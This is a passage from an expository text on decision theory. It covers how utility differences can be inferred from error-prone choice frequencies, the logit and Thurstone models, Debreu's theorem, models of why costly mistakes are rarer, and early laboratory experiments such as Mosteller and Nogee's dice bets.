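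Anyone who infers utility differences from choice frequencies has to assume that the options are about equally hard to judge, so that judges' impressions of each have about the same standard deviation. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, criticised the makers of handwriting scales for treating it as obvious that differences noticed equally often are equal. He imagined three specimens, A, B and C, where the standard deviation of judges' impressions is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and one and a half times as large for C as for B. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. Judges then prefer B to A 71 percent of the time, and C to B equally often, although the second gap is one and a half times the first.

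Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the fluctuations normal, so he did not think he was assuming that errors are normal. He thought experiments could test this definition, because a spacing that makes the fluctuations normal for one specimen might not do so for the others. He argued that only one shape of distribution could give consistent results. He had not carried out that test, and he kept the normal curve because it fitted the existing data closely.

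### Strengths, odds and the logit rule

A simpler model gives each option a positive strength v and sets P(a,b) = v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used it in 1952 to analyse paired comparisons. In 1959 Luce extended it to larger sets of options. Under his rule, which an obituary on Decision Science News calls the ratio rule, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options in the set.

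Luce derived the rule from an axiom about choices from a long list and from a shortlist of its options that includes the train. The probability of choosing the train from the long list must equal the probability of choosing any shortlisted option from the long list, multiplied by the probability of choosing the train when only the shortlist is available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, restate his theorem that, provided no option in a pair has zero probability, choices satisfy this axiom exactly when they follow the ratio rule. The axiom also implies that the odds of choosing the train over the bus do not depend on what else is on the list.

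Multiplying all the strengths by five changes no probability, so strength has a ratio scale. It is therefore meaningful to say that the train is 2.7 times as strong as the bus, but this means only that the commuter takes it 2.7 times as often. To get utilities that measure gaps by subtraction, we take logarithms. Setting u = ln v, so that v = exp(u), turns the ratio rule for two options into

P(a,b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

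The logit rule is the same formula with a precision λ, which sets how sharply choice responds to utility differences: P(a,b) = 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)). When Δ is zero, the agent takes each option half the time. As Δ grows, the probability of an error falls towards zero, and each extra unit of λΔ divides the odds of an error by about 2.7. The rule is also easy to invert, because the log odds, ln(P(a,b)/P(b,a)), equal λΔ.

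Thurstone's Case V and the logit rule both have the form P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), where F is an increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x). *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) calls every model of this form Fechnerian. One way to get such a model is to add an independent random error from the same distribution to each option's utility and let the agent take the option with the higher total. The two models differ only in F, which is normal for Case V and logistic for the logit rule.

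### How much the error curve matters

Suppose the commuter's exact choice probabilities are 0.731 for the train over the bus and 0.881 for the bus over walking. Under the logit rule with λ set to 1, the utility difference between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. The odds are 0.731/0.269 = 2.72 for the train over the bus and 7.40 for the bus over walking, so the utility differences are 1 and 2, and the second is twice the first. Adding them gives a difference of 3 between the train and walking, so the rule predicts that she will take the train over walking with probability 0.953.

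With normal errors, the same probabilities correspond to gaps of 0.616 and 1.180 standard deviations. The second gap is now only about 1.92 times the first. The two gaps sum to 1.796, which gives a probability of 0.964 of choosing the train over walking.

In principle, an observer could find out which prediction is right by watching her choose between the train and walking. But even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, the observer would need about 1,300 choices, or five years of working mornings, for the difference between 0.953 and 0.964 to be twice the sampling error.

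Less familiar curves give very different answers. By themselves, the two frequencies establish only that the gap from the bus to walking is the larger one. If the train has a utility of 1 and walking 0, the bus could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The logit rule puts it at 0.67 and normal errors put it at 0.66, but another curve could put it at 0.9. In that case the larger gap would be nine times the smaller one, and the probability of choosing the train over walking could be anything above 0.881. Davidson and Marschak also noted that with three options, a range of utilities for the middle one fits the frequencies. The logit and normal estimates agree because the two curves have nearly the same shape, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct. With so few options, the estimated sizes of the gaps depend on the error curve the observer assumes.

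### Debreu's theorem

More options can remove the need for the assumption about the error curve. Suppose the bus company can set any fare, and at some fare the commuter takes the train over the bus exactly as often as she takes the bus over walking. Davidson and Marschak call such an option a stochastic midpoint. Equal probabilities mean equal utility gaps whatever the error curve is, so at that fare the utility of the bus is halfway between those of the train and walking. An observer can then find the midpoint of each half, as the commuter did earlier, without asking her to compare her strengths of preference.

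Gerard Debreu stated the general result in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. He made three assumptions about the choice probabilities over a set of options:

- The agent always takes one of the two options it is offered, so P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1.
- The quadruple condition: for any four options, P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).
- Continuity: if P(b,a) ≥ q ≥ P(c,a) for some probability q, then there is an option d for which P(d,a) = q.

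If all three hold, there is a utility function u such that P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so it is cardinal. Davidson and Marschak reported this result with a further condition, that P(x,z) varies continuously with P(x,y) and P(y,z).

The quadruple condition is necessary for utility differences to order the probabilities. If they do, then P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) means that u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which means that P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d). Reversing this step proves the converse.

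For an example of a violation, suppose that the commuter can also take a taxi. She takes the train over the bus 80 percent of the time and the taxi over walking 70 percent of the time. When she chooses between the train and the taxi, she takes each equally often, so they must have the same utility. Since the bus is further below the train than walking is below the taxi, the bus must have a lower utility than walking. But if she also takes the bus over walking 60 percent of the time, the bus must have the higher utility. No utilities can fit all four frequencies, whatever error curve we choose.

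The proof that the conditions are sufficient has a geometric version. We put one option on each axis of a graph and draw a curve through all the pairs (x, y) that have the same P(x,y). If we can stretch the axes so that these curves become parallel straight lines, the stretched axes measure utility, because each line contains the pairs with the same utility difference. In his 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, Debreu used one theorem about three families of parallel lines to derive cardinal utility from choice frequencies, gambles and bundles of goods.

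Continuity supplies the rich set of options. Without it, the utilities are usually not unique, as with the three ways of getting to work, and the quadruple condition may not guarantee that they exist. For a known finite set, an observer can write an inequality for each comparison of gaps and check whether any utilities satisfy them all. This is manageable for four options, which have six gaps between them. For an unknown and possibly finite number of options, Davidson and Marschak knew of no sufficient set of axioms. They reported a conjecture by Dana Scott and Suppes that none was possible within certain natural limits on the form of the axioms.

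With enough options, an observer can fix the utilities from the midpoints, then plot the choice probabilities against the utility differences to see whether the error curve is logistic, normal or something else. *Time will tell* (2018) uses response times for a similar purpose. If people decide faster when the utility difference is larger, the times carry information about the shape of the curve. If the data also fit a Fechnerian model, an observer with choices and response times for a against b and for c against b can predict the unseen P(a,c).

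An ordinalist can still object, as Baumol did to the index for gambles, that the scale is cardinal only relative to a formula. In the logit example, the train, the bus and walking have utilities of 3, 2 and 0, and their strengths in Luce's model are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Ratios of strengths give exactly the same frequencies as differences in utility. But the difference in strength is 12.7 between the train and the bus and 6.4 between the bus and walking, which reverses the order of the utility gaps. Debreu's theorem shows that we can represent the frequencies by differences. We need Fechner's principle as a further assumption to conclude that those differences are strengths of preference.

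### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

The quadruple condition involves four options at a time and is awkward to test. Davidson and Marschak therefore tested consequences of it that involve only three. Both concern an agent that takes a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that it take a over c at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that P(a,c) be at least as large as the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c).

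If the commuter takes the train over the bus 60 percent of the time, the bus over walking 60 percent of the time and walking over the train 60 percent of the time, she violates the weak condition, and we cannot even rank her options by which of two she takes more often. If her frequencies satisfy the condition, we can rank her options this way, but the gaps between them might not be meaningful. For example, suppose she takes the train over the bus with probability 0.731 and the bus over walking with probability 0.881. The weak condition then requires only that she take the train over walking at least half the time, so a probability of 0.8 would satisfy it.

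That value violates the strong condition, which requires at least 0.881. All Fechnerian models satisfy this condition, because the gap from the train to walking is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps it contains, and a larger gap cannot have a lower choice probability. The models differ in how far the predicted probability exceeds 0.881.

Davidson and Marschak say that for three options the strong condition is also sufficient for a utility function, but P(a,c) must then be strictly larger than both P(a,b) and P(b,c) whenever those two are above one half. Suppose an agent errs 10 percent of the time, however serious the mistake, so that it chooses the better option in every pair with probability 0.9. It satisfies the strong condition, which only requires P(a,c) to be at least as large as the other two. But if equal probabilities meant equal utility gaps, the gap from a to c would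 equal the gap from a to b, so b and c would have the same utility, even though the agent chooses b over c 90 percent of the time. An experiment that finds strong stochastic transitivity is therefore weaker evidence for utility differences than it may seem, because a constant error rate can also satisfy it.

### Precision and the unit of utility

In the logit rule, λ and Δ appear only as a product, so multiplying all the agent's utilities by 10 and dividing λ by 10 leaves every choice probability the same. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 with a precision of 1 fit the commuter's choices just as well as utilities of 1, 0.67 and 0 with a precision of 3. A precision of 3 therefore has no meaning until we fix the unit of utility.

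Two conventions are common. The first is to set λ to 1, so that a utility difference of 1 is the difference at which the agent chooses the better option with probability 0.731. Thurstone did something similar when he took the standard deviation of the judge's reactions as his unit. The second convention is to set the utility of the best option to 1 and the worst to 0, and estimate λ from the data.

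Choice frequencies do not give a common unit for comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's. Suppose Ann chooses the comedy over the thriller 95.3 percent of the time and Ben does so 73.1 percent of the time. Under the logit rule, λΔ is 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben. Ann may care three times as much as Ben which film she sees, or she may care as much as he does and be three times as sensitive to the difference. Observing their choices between other films would not settle the question, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive constant and dividing λ by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged.

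Changes in one person's precision are easier to measure. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study an agent that faces the same options with different amounts of time to think. They assume that its utilities stay fixed and that its noise, the reciprocal of precision, depends on the time available. They prove that the utilities are then cardinal and that the noise is unique once the utility scale is chosen (unless the time available makes no difference to the choices). If the commuter's log-odds for two choices are 0.5 and 1 when she has five seconds, and 1 and 2 when she has a minute, the extra time has doubled her precision. We can say this without choosing a unit, but only because we assume that thinking longer doesn't change how much she cares.

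Their model also separates preference from bias. A commuter with no time to think might take the train three times as often as the bus from habit alone. If a minute's thought raises the odds to six to one, only the doubling counts as evidence about her preferences. They measure her preference by the change in log-odds, here ln 2 (about 0.69). Someone who looked only at her considered choices would get ln 6 (about 1.79).

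They call a utility function that accounts for such changes psychometric. It ranks the options, its differences order the strengths of preference, and the absolute size of those differences shows which comparisons are easier to make. Their central axiom is that if thinking moves the log-odds further in favour of a over b than in favour of c over d, it must do so for every amount of thinking time. Data could contradict this axiom, so the model is testable. They acknowledge that the model equates strength of preference with the strength of the evidence that the agent gathers while thinking, an assumption that someone who doubts Fechner's principle would reject.

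### Choices that never vary

Davidson and Marschak quote a psychologists' adage that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". People offered six cents or five cents always take the six cents, and people offered $5,000 or nothing always take the $5,000. Both probabilities are 1, so without the exception, Fechner's principle would absurdly imply that the extra cent adds as much utility as the $5,000.

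Such cases also break the quadruple condition. If the two probabilities are equal, the condition requires people to choose six cents over $5,000 at least as often as five cents over nothing, but they never do the first and always do the second. An experimenter can't solve this by not offering such pairs, because Debreu's conditions apply to every pair in the set. Davidson and Marschak suggested restricting the principle to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but they did not work out the axioms this would need and warned that doing so might not be trivial.

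Without errors, choices give only an ordinal scale. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues imagine someone who earns a euro for every black square in the QR code he chooses. The four codes have 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares. If he has time to count them all, he always chooses the one with 248, and he would do the same if none of the others had more than 100. His choices therefore show which code he prefers but not how much he would lose by taking another.

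*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) accounts for both certain and uncertain choices by giving the agent two utility functions. The first is ordinal and determines the certain choices. The second matters only between options that are tied on the first, where the choice probabilities depend on differences in the second utility. If all the agent's choices are certain, the second function has no effect on its behaviour. The theory avoids the absurd conclusion about the extra cent, but it leaves the size of every certain preference undefined.

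In practice, an observer sees only an unbroken run of choices, never a probability of exactly 1. If the commuter takes the train over walking on 100 mornings out of 100, the logit rule gives an infinite utility difference as the best estimate. But a true probability of 0.97 would produce such a run about one time in twenty, so we can conclude only that λΔ is probably above 3.5. Estimates from frequencies just below 1 are also unreliable. A change from 98 to 99 choices out of 100 raises the estimated gap by 0.70, while a change from 54 to 55 raises it by 0.04. Thurstone recommended giving extreme frequencies less weight for this reason.

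Choice frequencies can still measure a large utility gap if there are enough options in between. Suppose ten steps lead from one journey to a much better one, and at each step the commuter chooses the better journey with probability 0.731. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, each step is a utility difference of 1, so the whole gap is 10, although she would choose the worst journey over the best only about once in 22,000 tries. This method doesn't work for plain sums of money, because people don't confuse even neighbouring sums. To measure the utility of money by choice frequencies, an experimenter has to use options that people find hard to compare, such as gambles for money.

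### Measuring utility from error-prone gambles

Gambles bring in a second measure of utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's index comes from the chances at which an agent is indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome, while the Fechnerian scale comes from the frequencies of its choices, so the two could disagree. Davidson and Marschak proposed a condition that would make them match for even-odds gambles. If the agent considers a gamble equally likely to give a or b, the gamble's utility should be halfway between theirs, and the agent should choose a over the gamble as often as it chooses the gamble over b.

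A mismatch can be hard to detect, as in the commuter's case. Her indifference between the bus and a 0.7 chance of the train implied a utility of 0.7 for the bus, but the logit rule gives 0.67. If 0.67 were right and she also followed the logit rule for gambles, she would choose that gamble over the bus about 52.5 percent of the time instead of 50.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, assume that the two scales are the same. In their model, the agent values each gamble at its expected utility plus a random error and chooses the one with the higher total. They assume the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Choices then follow the logit rule, in which the log-odds of choosing one gamble over another equal the difference in their expected utilities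 divided by σ, the scale of the error.

Chen and Liu set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of the largest sum at 1, which fixes the unit and allows σ to be estimated. They then compute the utility function and the σ that together make the observed choices most probable. To keep the estimates sensible, they require that more money is never worse, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that utility never rises too steeply. Unlike many earlier methods, theirs does not assume a particular formula for the utility function. They cite evidence that people's choices between gambles are consistent about 75 to 85 percent of the time, so treating every answer as exact would produce many contradictions.

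Chen and Liu prove that, for suitably chosen gambles, the estimate approaches the true utility function as the number of choices grows. Their numerical tests support this, but they used a simulated decision maker, so they show that the method can recover a utility function when the model is true. If a real investor's errors followed a different curve, or if the two scales differed, the method would still produce a single utility function, but its utility differences might match neither her attitude to risk nor the pattern of her errors.

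## Why costlier mistakes may be rarer

Chen and Liu assume that errors become rarer as the utility difference grows, as does everyone who uses the logit rule. Several theories of how agents choose try to explain why. In the simplest, the agent misjudges the value of its options by a random amount. In others, it stops gathering evidence too soon, finds that accuracy takes too much effort, or has only a rough sense of the numbers involved. These theories all lead to error curves of a similar shape, but they differ on what happens inside the agent and on what happens when all the stakes are doubled.

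### Random errors of valuation

If the commuter misjudges the train's utility by a random amount ε₁ and the bus's by ε₂, she wrongly takes the bus when u(b) + ε₂ > u(a) + ε₁, or equivalently when ε₂ − ε₁ > Δ. Her error rate is therefore the probability that ε₂ − ε₁ exceeds Δ. A larger Δ cannot raise this probability, whatever the distribution of the noise.

Thurstone's Case V assumes that the terms are independent and normal with the same standard deviation σ. The error rate is then Φ(−Δ/(√2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 1, she errs 24 percent of the time when Δ is 1 and 8 percent when Δ is 2.

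The Gumbel case gives the logit rule. A standard Gumbel term is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Define T₁ = exp(−(u(a) + ε₁)), which is small when the train's total is high. The probability that T₁ exceeds t is then exp(−t·exp(u(a))), which is also the probability of waiting longer than t for an event that occurs at a constant rate of exp(u(a)). The commuter's choice is therefore like a race between two alarms, one for each option, in which she takes the option whose alarm rings first. The chance that the bus alarm rings first is its share of the total rate:

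exp(u(b))/(exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))) = 1/(1 + exp(Δ)).

If we multiply the noise by σ, Δ becomes Δ/σ, so the precision λ is 1/σ.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, object that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise should have this distribution. For choices between two options, the exact distribution hardly matters, because the normal curve is so similar. The model predicts fewer errors as Δ grows because it assumes that the noise stays the same size. If the commuter's misjudgements were twice as large in choices that mattered twice as much, her error rate would stay the same, and nothing in the model explains why that doesn't happen.

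### Evidence that accumulates

The commuter might instead decide by recalling past journeys one at a time. Each memory scores a point for the train or the bus, and she stops when one leads by three points. Suppose each memory favours the train with probability 0.6. Every sequence of memories that ends with the bus three points ahead can be turned into one that ends with the train three points ahead by giving each point to the other side. The new sequence has three more train points and three fewer bus points, so it is (0.6/0.4)³ = 3.375 times as likely. The odds that she correctly chooses the train are therefore 3.375 to 1, and she errs 23 percent of the time.

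The drift-diffusion model, which goes back to the psychologist Roger Ratcliff in 1978, replaces the points with a continuous flow of evidence. The balance of evidence starts at zero and moves towards the better option at an average rate called the drift, with random fluctuations of size s. The agent chooses correctly if the balance reaches A before it reaches −A. If we divide the flow into tiny steps of size h, the odds that a step goes the right way are about exp(2·drift·h/s²), and the winning side must lead by A/h steps. By the mirror-image argument, the error probability is

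1/(1 + exp(2A·drift/s²)).

If the drift is proportional to the utility difference, equal to gΔ, this is the logit rule with λ = 2Ag/s². An agent is more precise if it requires more evidence before choosing, if a given utility difference produces faster drift, or if the evidence is less noisy.

Unlike the model of random valuation errors, this model also predicts how long a choice takes. The average time is (A/drift) × tanh(A·drift/s²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and it is longest when the options are equally good. With λ = 1, the average time is 92 percent of the time for a tie when Δ = 1, 76 percent when Δ = 2, and 48 percent when Δ = 4. The model therefore predicts that close choices are both slower and more error-prone.

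Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the model in terms of nerve cells. Two populations of cells respond to the two options, their average firing rates represent the options' values, and the balance of evidence is the accumulated difference in firing. The agent tests which option is worth more without ever finding out how much either is worth. Past experience can start the balance closer to one option. For example, if λ = 1 and Δ = 1, starting the balance halfway towards the worse option raises the error rate from 27 to 54 percent.

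The model also extends to longer menus. The agent holds one option as its provisional choice, compares it with another, keeps the winner and repeats this until time runs out. It never permanently rules out a losing option, since the comparison may have been wrong. If no option has a head start, the probability of choosing each option approaches the logit rule for the whole menu as the number of comparisons grows.

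### Paying for accuracy

A commuter may know that she prefers the train and still press the wrong button on the ticket machine. In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) derive the logit rule from a model that subtracts the effort of avoiding such mistakes from the utility of the outcome.

With two options, let p be the probability that the agent carries out the better choice. Without effort, p is one half. Suppose that raising it costs κ times the relative entropy p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)), which measures how far p is from fifty-fifty. The agent then chooses p to maximise

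pΔ − κ[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

At the maximum, the utility gained from a little more accuracy equals the utility lost in achieving it, so Δ = κ ln(p/(1 − p)). Solving for p gives the logit rule with λ = 1/κ.

When κ and Δ are both 1, the best p is 0.731. Compared with tossing a coin, this raises expected utility by 0.231 at a cost of 0.111. Perfect accuracy would raise it by 0.5 but cost 0.693, so tossing a coin would be better. The cost of removing one more error rises without limit as errors approach zero, so the agent always makes some errors.

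Matějka and McKay study an agent who does not yet know which option is better. The agent knows what the payoffs might be and how likely each possibility is, and can learn more at a cost of κ times the expected fall in entropy, which here measures the agent's uncertainty. This is roughly like paying for each answer to yes-or-no questions that the agent chooses. In one of their examples, a traveller knows how long the train takes but not whether each of two buses, one red and one blue, is fast. If the train is at least as good as a fast bus, he does not gather any information. If he knows that exactly one bus is fast and that it beats the train, he only tries to find out which bus it is.

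Their main theorem is that the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to w·exp(v/κ), where v is the option's true payoff and w is the probability, before the agent learns anything, that it will choose that option. When the options look alike beforehand, the weights w are equal and the logit rule follows with λ = 1/κ, without assuming Gumbel noise. Otherwise, the choice also depends on how good each option looked beforehand. Suppose that κ is 1 and that route B is better than route A by 1, but A looked so promising that its weight is four times as large. The odds of choosing B are then e/4 ≈ 0.68, so the agent makes the wrong choice about 60 percent of the time.

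The logit shape comes from measuring the cost of information by entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that under other measures of information cost, an agent with given prior beliefs can make the same choices as any model that adds random noise to utility. Normal errors are therefore just as compatible with information costs as logistic ones. The entropy formula is also used independently in physics, where exponential weights of the same form describe how a heated system spreads over its energy levels, with inverse temperature in the role of λ. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) builds a theory of limited rationality on this parallel.

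### Misjudging the numbers

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) places the noise earlier, in the agent's sense of how large the amounts are. People who glance at two clouds of dots can tell 10 from 12 about as reliably as 100 from 120. The paper models this by treating the impression of a number n as a draw from a normal distribution around ln n, with the same standard deviation ν for every n. Accuracy then depends on the ratio of the two numbers, because equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale.

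They apply the same idea to a choice between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. The agent wants as much money as possible on average. Because it knows that its impressions are noisy, it adjusts its estimates of X and C towards the amounts it normally expects. The probability that it takes the gamble is

Φ((ln(X/C) − (1/β) ln(1/p))/(√2ν)),

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to its impressions. With perfectly precise impressions β would be 1, and the agent would be indifferent when pX = C. With noise, β is smaller and the gamble has to be better than fair. For instance, with noise levels that they use to fit an older experiment, a 58 percent chance of $17.50 is worth slightly more on average than a sure $10, but the agent refuses it more than half the time. The same imprecision thus makes choices random and makes the agent look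 averse to risk.

To test the model, they gave 20 students at Columbia University several hundred choices each between a sure amount and a gamble. The sure amount was one of six sums between $5.55 and $31.40, and the gamble was a 58 percent chance of winning between one and four times that sum. They avoided round numbers to discourage mental arithmetic and repeated each choice several times in random order.

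According to the model, only the ratio of X to C should matter. A student who turns down a 58 percent chance of $13.20 for a sure $5.55 gives up $2.11 on average. One who turns down the same chance of $52.80 for a sure $22.20 gives up $8.42. The second mistake costs four times as much but should be equally common under the model. When plotted against X/C, the choice frequencies for the six sure amounts nearly coincided, as the model predicts, although the curve for $31.40 was flatter than the others.

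The model also fitted better than models that add normal or Gumbel noise to a gamble's expected utility. Even against the closest of these, with separate estimates for each student, the data favoured it by a factor of more than 10²⁶. That figure assumes that one of the models is exactly right, so it is better read as showing that the model fits clearly better than these rivals than that it is almost certainly true. Khaw and colleagues acknowledge that Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who used real prizes of hundreds of dollars, found that people became more risk-averse as the prizes grew. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) try to explain such changes by cognitive noise too.

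The theory helps explain why people never take five cents over six but do waver between gambles. Khaw and colleagues expect no errors between a sure $20 and a sure $22, because anyone who can count knows that $22 is more. People fall back on rough impressions when they can't tell at a glance from the exact numbers which option is better. In those cases, a costlier mistake is rarer only if the loss is larger in proportion to the sums involved.

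### The biological cost of a bad choice

In 1986, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston gave behavioural ecologists a way to measure mistakes. The cost of a suboptimal act is how much it reduces an animal's expected reproductive success, compared with the best act available. The philosopher David Spurrett quotes their view that any evolutionary explanation of behaviour needs such a "common currency". It lets a biologist compare feeding with hiding, although one brings food and the other safety.

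Natural selection acts more strongly on mistakes that do more harm. A bird that often picks the slightly poorer of two bushes will have only slightly fewer descendants, so the habit can persist for a long time, whereas a bird that often ignores hawks is unlikely to have any. But selection also depends on how often a mistake arises, and it needs many generations to work. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea. They still do this beside a lit road, where it can kill them. If this explanation is right, very harmful mistakes will be rare only in situations that a species has met often.

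Glimcher (2022) also considers the resources the brain itself uses. Making the choice mechanism more precise takes increasing resources while the benefits of extra precision decline, so a well-adapted brain is less than perfectly accurate. This is the same trade-off as in Mattsson and Weibull's model, except that it could have been settled by evolution rather than by the individual animal.

### Which differences cause the largest losses

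Under the logit rule with λ = 1, an agent errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ)) and loses Δ when it does. The average loss per choice is therefore Δ/(1 + exp(Δ)). The last column of the table gives the average loss for an agent that errs 10 percent of the time regardless of Δ.

| Utility difference Δ | Error rate | Average loss | Average loss with a constant 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
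| 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The average loss under the logit rule peaks at about 0.28, when Δ is near 1.28 and the agent errs 22 percent of the time. It is lower at smaller differences because the mistakes, though more common, are less serious, and at larger differences because mistakes become rare. If all sizes of difference come up equally often, advice would help this agent most with choices of middling importance, whereas an agent with a constant error rate would need it most for the most important choices. With precision λ, the peak is a loss of 0.28/λ at a difference of 1.28/λ, so doubling the precision halves the maximum average loss.

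These error rates can also look like a change of preference. *Noise and Bias* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani, 2025) discusses the common ratio effect, in which most people prefer a smaller sure sum to a larger risky one, but take the riskier option when an experimenter scales down all the chances by the same factor. This pattern violates independence. But under expected utility, dividing all the chances by four also divides Δ by four, so someone who prefers the sure sum with Δ = 2 would err 12 percent of the time in the original choice and 38 percent in the scaled-down one. If she faced both, she would switch from safe to risky 33 percent of the time and from risky to safe only 7 percent of the time, even though her preferences satisfy independence.

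Such errors cannot explain everything, because she would still choose the safer option more than half the time in both choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore combine noisy valuation with shortcuts such as taking any option with a certain payoff. In their model, a shortcut raises the error rate when it leads to the worse option and lowers it when it leads to the better one, even if Δ is the same.

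### Taking more care when more is at stake

The table assumes that λ is fixed, but the agent can still pay more attention when the payoffs are larger. In Matějka and McKay's model, it acquires more information in those cases, and the result is the logit rule with a fixed λ of 1/κ, where κ is the utility it gives up per unit of information. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect on its choices as dividing κ by ten.

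They contrast this with an earlier version by the economist Christopher Sims, in which the agent has a fixed capacity for information. This agent has no spare attention when the stakes rise, so multiplying every payoff by ten would not change its choice probabilities. Within a given problem, it would still avoid larger losses more reliably than smaller ones.

λ itself rises if the agent becomes more precise per unit of utility. In the drift-diffusion model it can do this by demanding more evidence, but doubling A quadruples the average time it spends on a near tie. Suppose that λ equals Δ, so that the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(Δ²)). The agent then errs 27 percent of the time when Δ is 1, as before, but only 1.8 percent of the time when Δ is 2, and about once in nine million choices when Δ is 4. The average loss now peaks at a difference of about 0.86. An observer who assumed that λ was always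 1 would estimate differences of 1 and 2 as 1 and 4. The order would be right but the ratio would be wrong. Midpoints would correct the mistake, because equal utility differences would still produce equal error rates.

Error rates are a less reliable guide to utility differences if care depends on the type of choice. Someone might choose between jobs with a precision of 3 and between lunches with a precision of 1. If the utility difference is 1 for the jobs and 2 for the lunches, she errs 4.7 percent of the time over the jobs and 11.9 percent over the lunches. An observer who went by her error rates would wrongly conclude that the jobs differed more in utility. This is a realistic worry because an agent usually has to decide how carefully to think before it knows how far apart the options are, so it can only go by clues, such as the fact that choices of job tend to matter.

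### Whether the utilities are inside the agent

The neural version of the drift-diffusion model treats utility most literally as a quantity inside the agent, because nerve cells signal the value of each option and the difference between the signals drives the choice. But the calculation requires only a drift, so the commuter who recalls past journeys need not store a utility for the train or the bus, as long as her memories favour the better option more often when it is better by a wider margin.

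Taken at face value, noisy valuation also describes an inner process, in which the agent reads its own utilities inaccurately. But an observer can also use it to summarize choice frequencies, with the random terms standing for whatever the observer doesn't know. Models in which accuracy takes effort require utility and effort to share a scale, because the agent trades one for the other. That makes utility differences meaningful within the model, but an agent shaped by training or habit could behave as if it were making the trade-off without calculating it. McNamara and Houston's measure doesn't require any inner process in the animal, because a biologist calculates the loss from a mistake using the number of descendants.

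Khaw and colleagues do model noisy mental quantities, but these represent sums of money. For small gambles, the curvature of the utility function does not affect their predictions. A utility function fitted to the choices of the students they tested would be curved, but the curve would describe how people perceive numbers.

Choice frequencies alone may not show which account is right. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) built three models: one in which making choices less random takes effort, one based on how nerve cells encode value, and one stated purely as a rule about choices. They proved that any behaviour that fits one model also fits the other two. An observer would need other evidence, such as response times or nerve cell activity, to find out whether an agent contains anything like a utility.

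## Experiments on error rates and utility differences

The prediction that people make an error less often when it would lose them more utility is hard to test, because experimenters can observe choices but not utilities. Some experimenters have estimated people's utilities from one set of choices and used the estimates to predict another set. Others have given people tasks for which the experimenters know the right answer.

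### Betting on dice

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) describes one of the first attempts to measure utility in a laboratory. Nine undergraduates and five members of the National Guard completed the experiment, which ran at Harvard in 1948 and 1949. Each player saw a poker hand and a sum of money, and could bet five cents to win that sum by beating the hand with a roll of five dice. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1950 that the students gambled with their pay of $1 an hour and kept their winnings. About half the offers were worse than a fair bet. The students held out for fair odds, while the Guardsmen often accepted worse ones.

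Mosteller and Nogee made the same kind of offer many times with different prizes, and took a player to be indifferent at the prize he accepted half the time. Suppose he has a one in three chance of beating a certain hand and accepts half the time when the prize is 12 cents. If passing has a utility of 0 and losing five cents has a utility of −1, indifference means that u(12 cents)/3 − 2/3 = 0, so 12 cents has a utility of 2. A player who cared only about his average winnings would have been indifferent at 10 cents. Other hands give other points on his utility curve.

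Mosteller and Nogee plotted how often a player accepted bets at each level of average gain or loss in utility, and the points rose in an S-shape. The player usually refused bad bets, usually accepted good ones and accepted those in between only some of the time. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* reports that Mosteller and Nogee took their results to support both measurable utility and expected utility theory.

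The plots are weaker evidence than they look. They showed selected players, and they had to pass through 50 percent at a utility difference of zero because Mosteller and Nogee had used the 50 percent points to construct the utilities. They acknowledged this.

### Counting cycles

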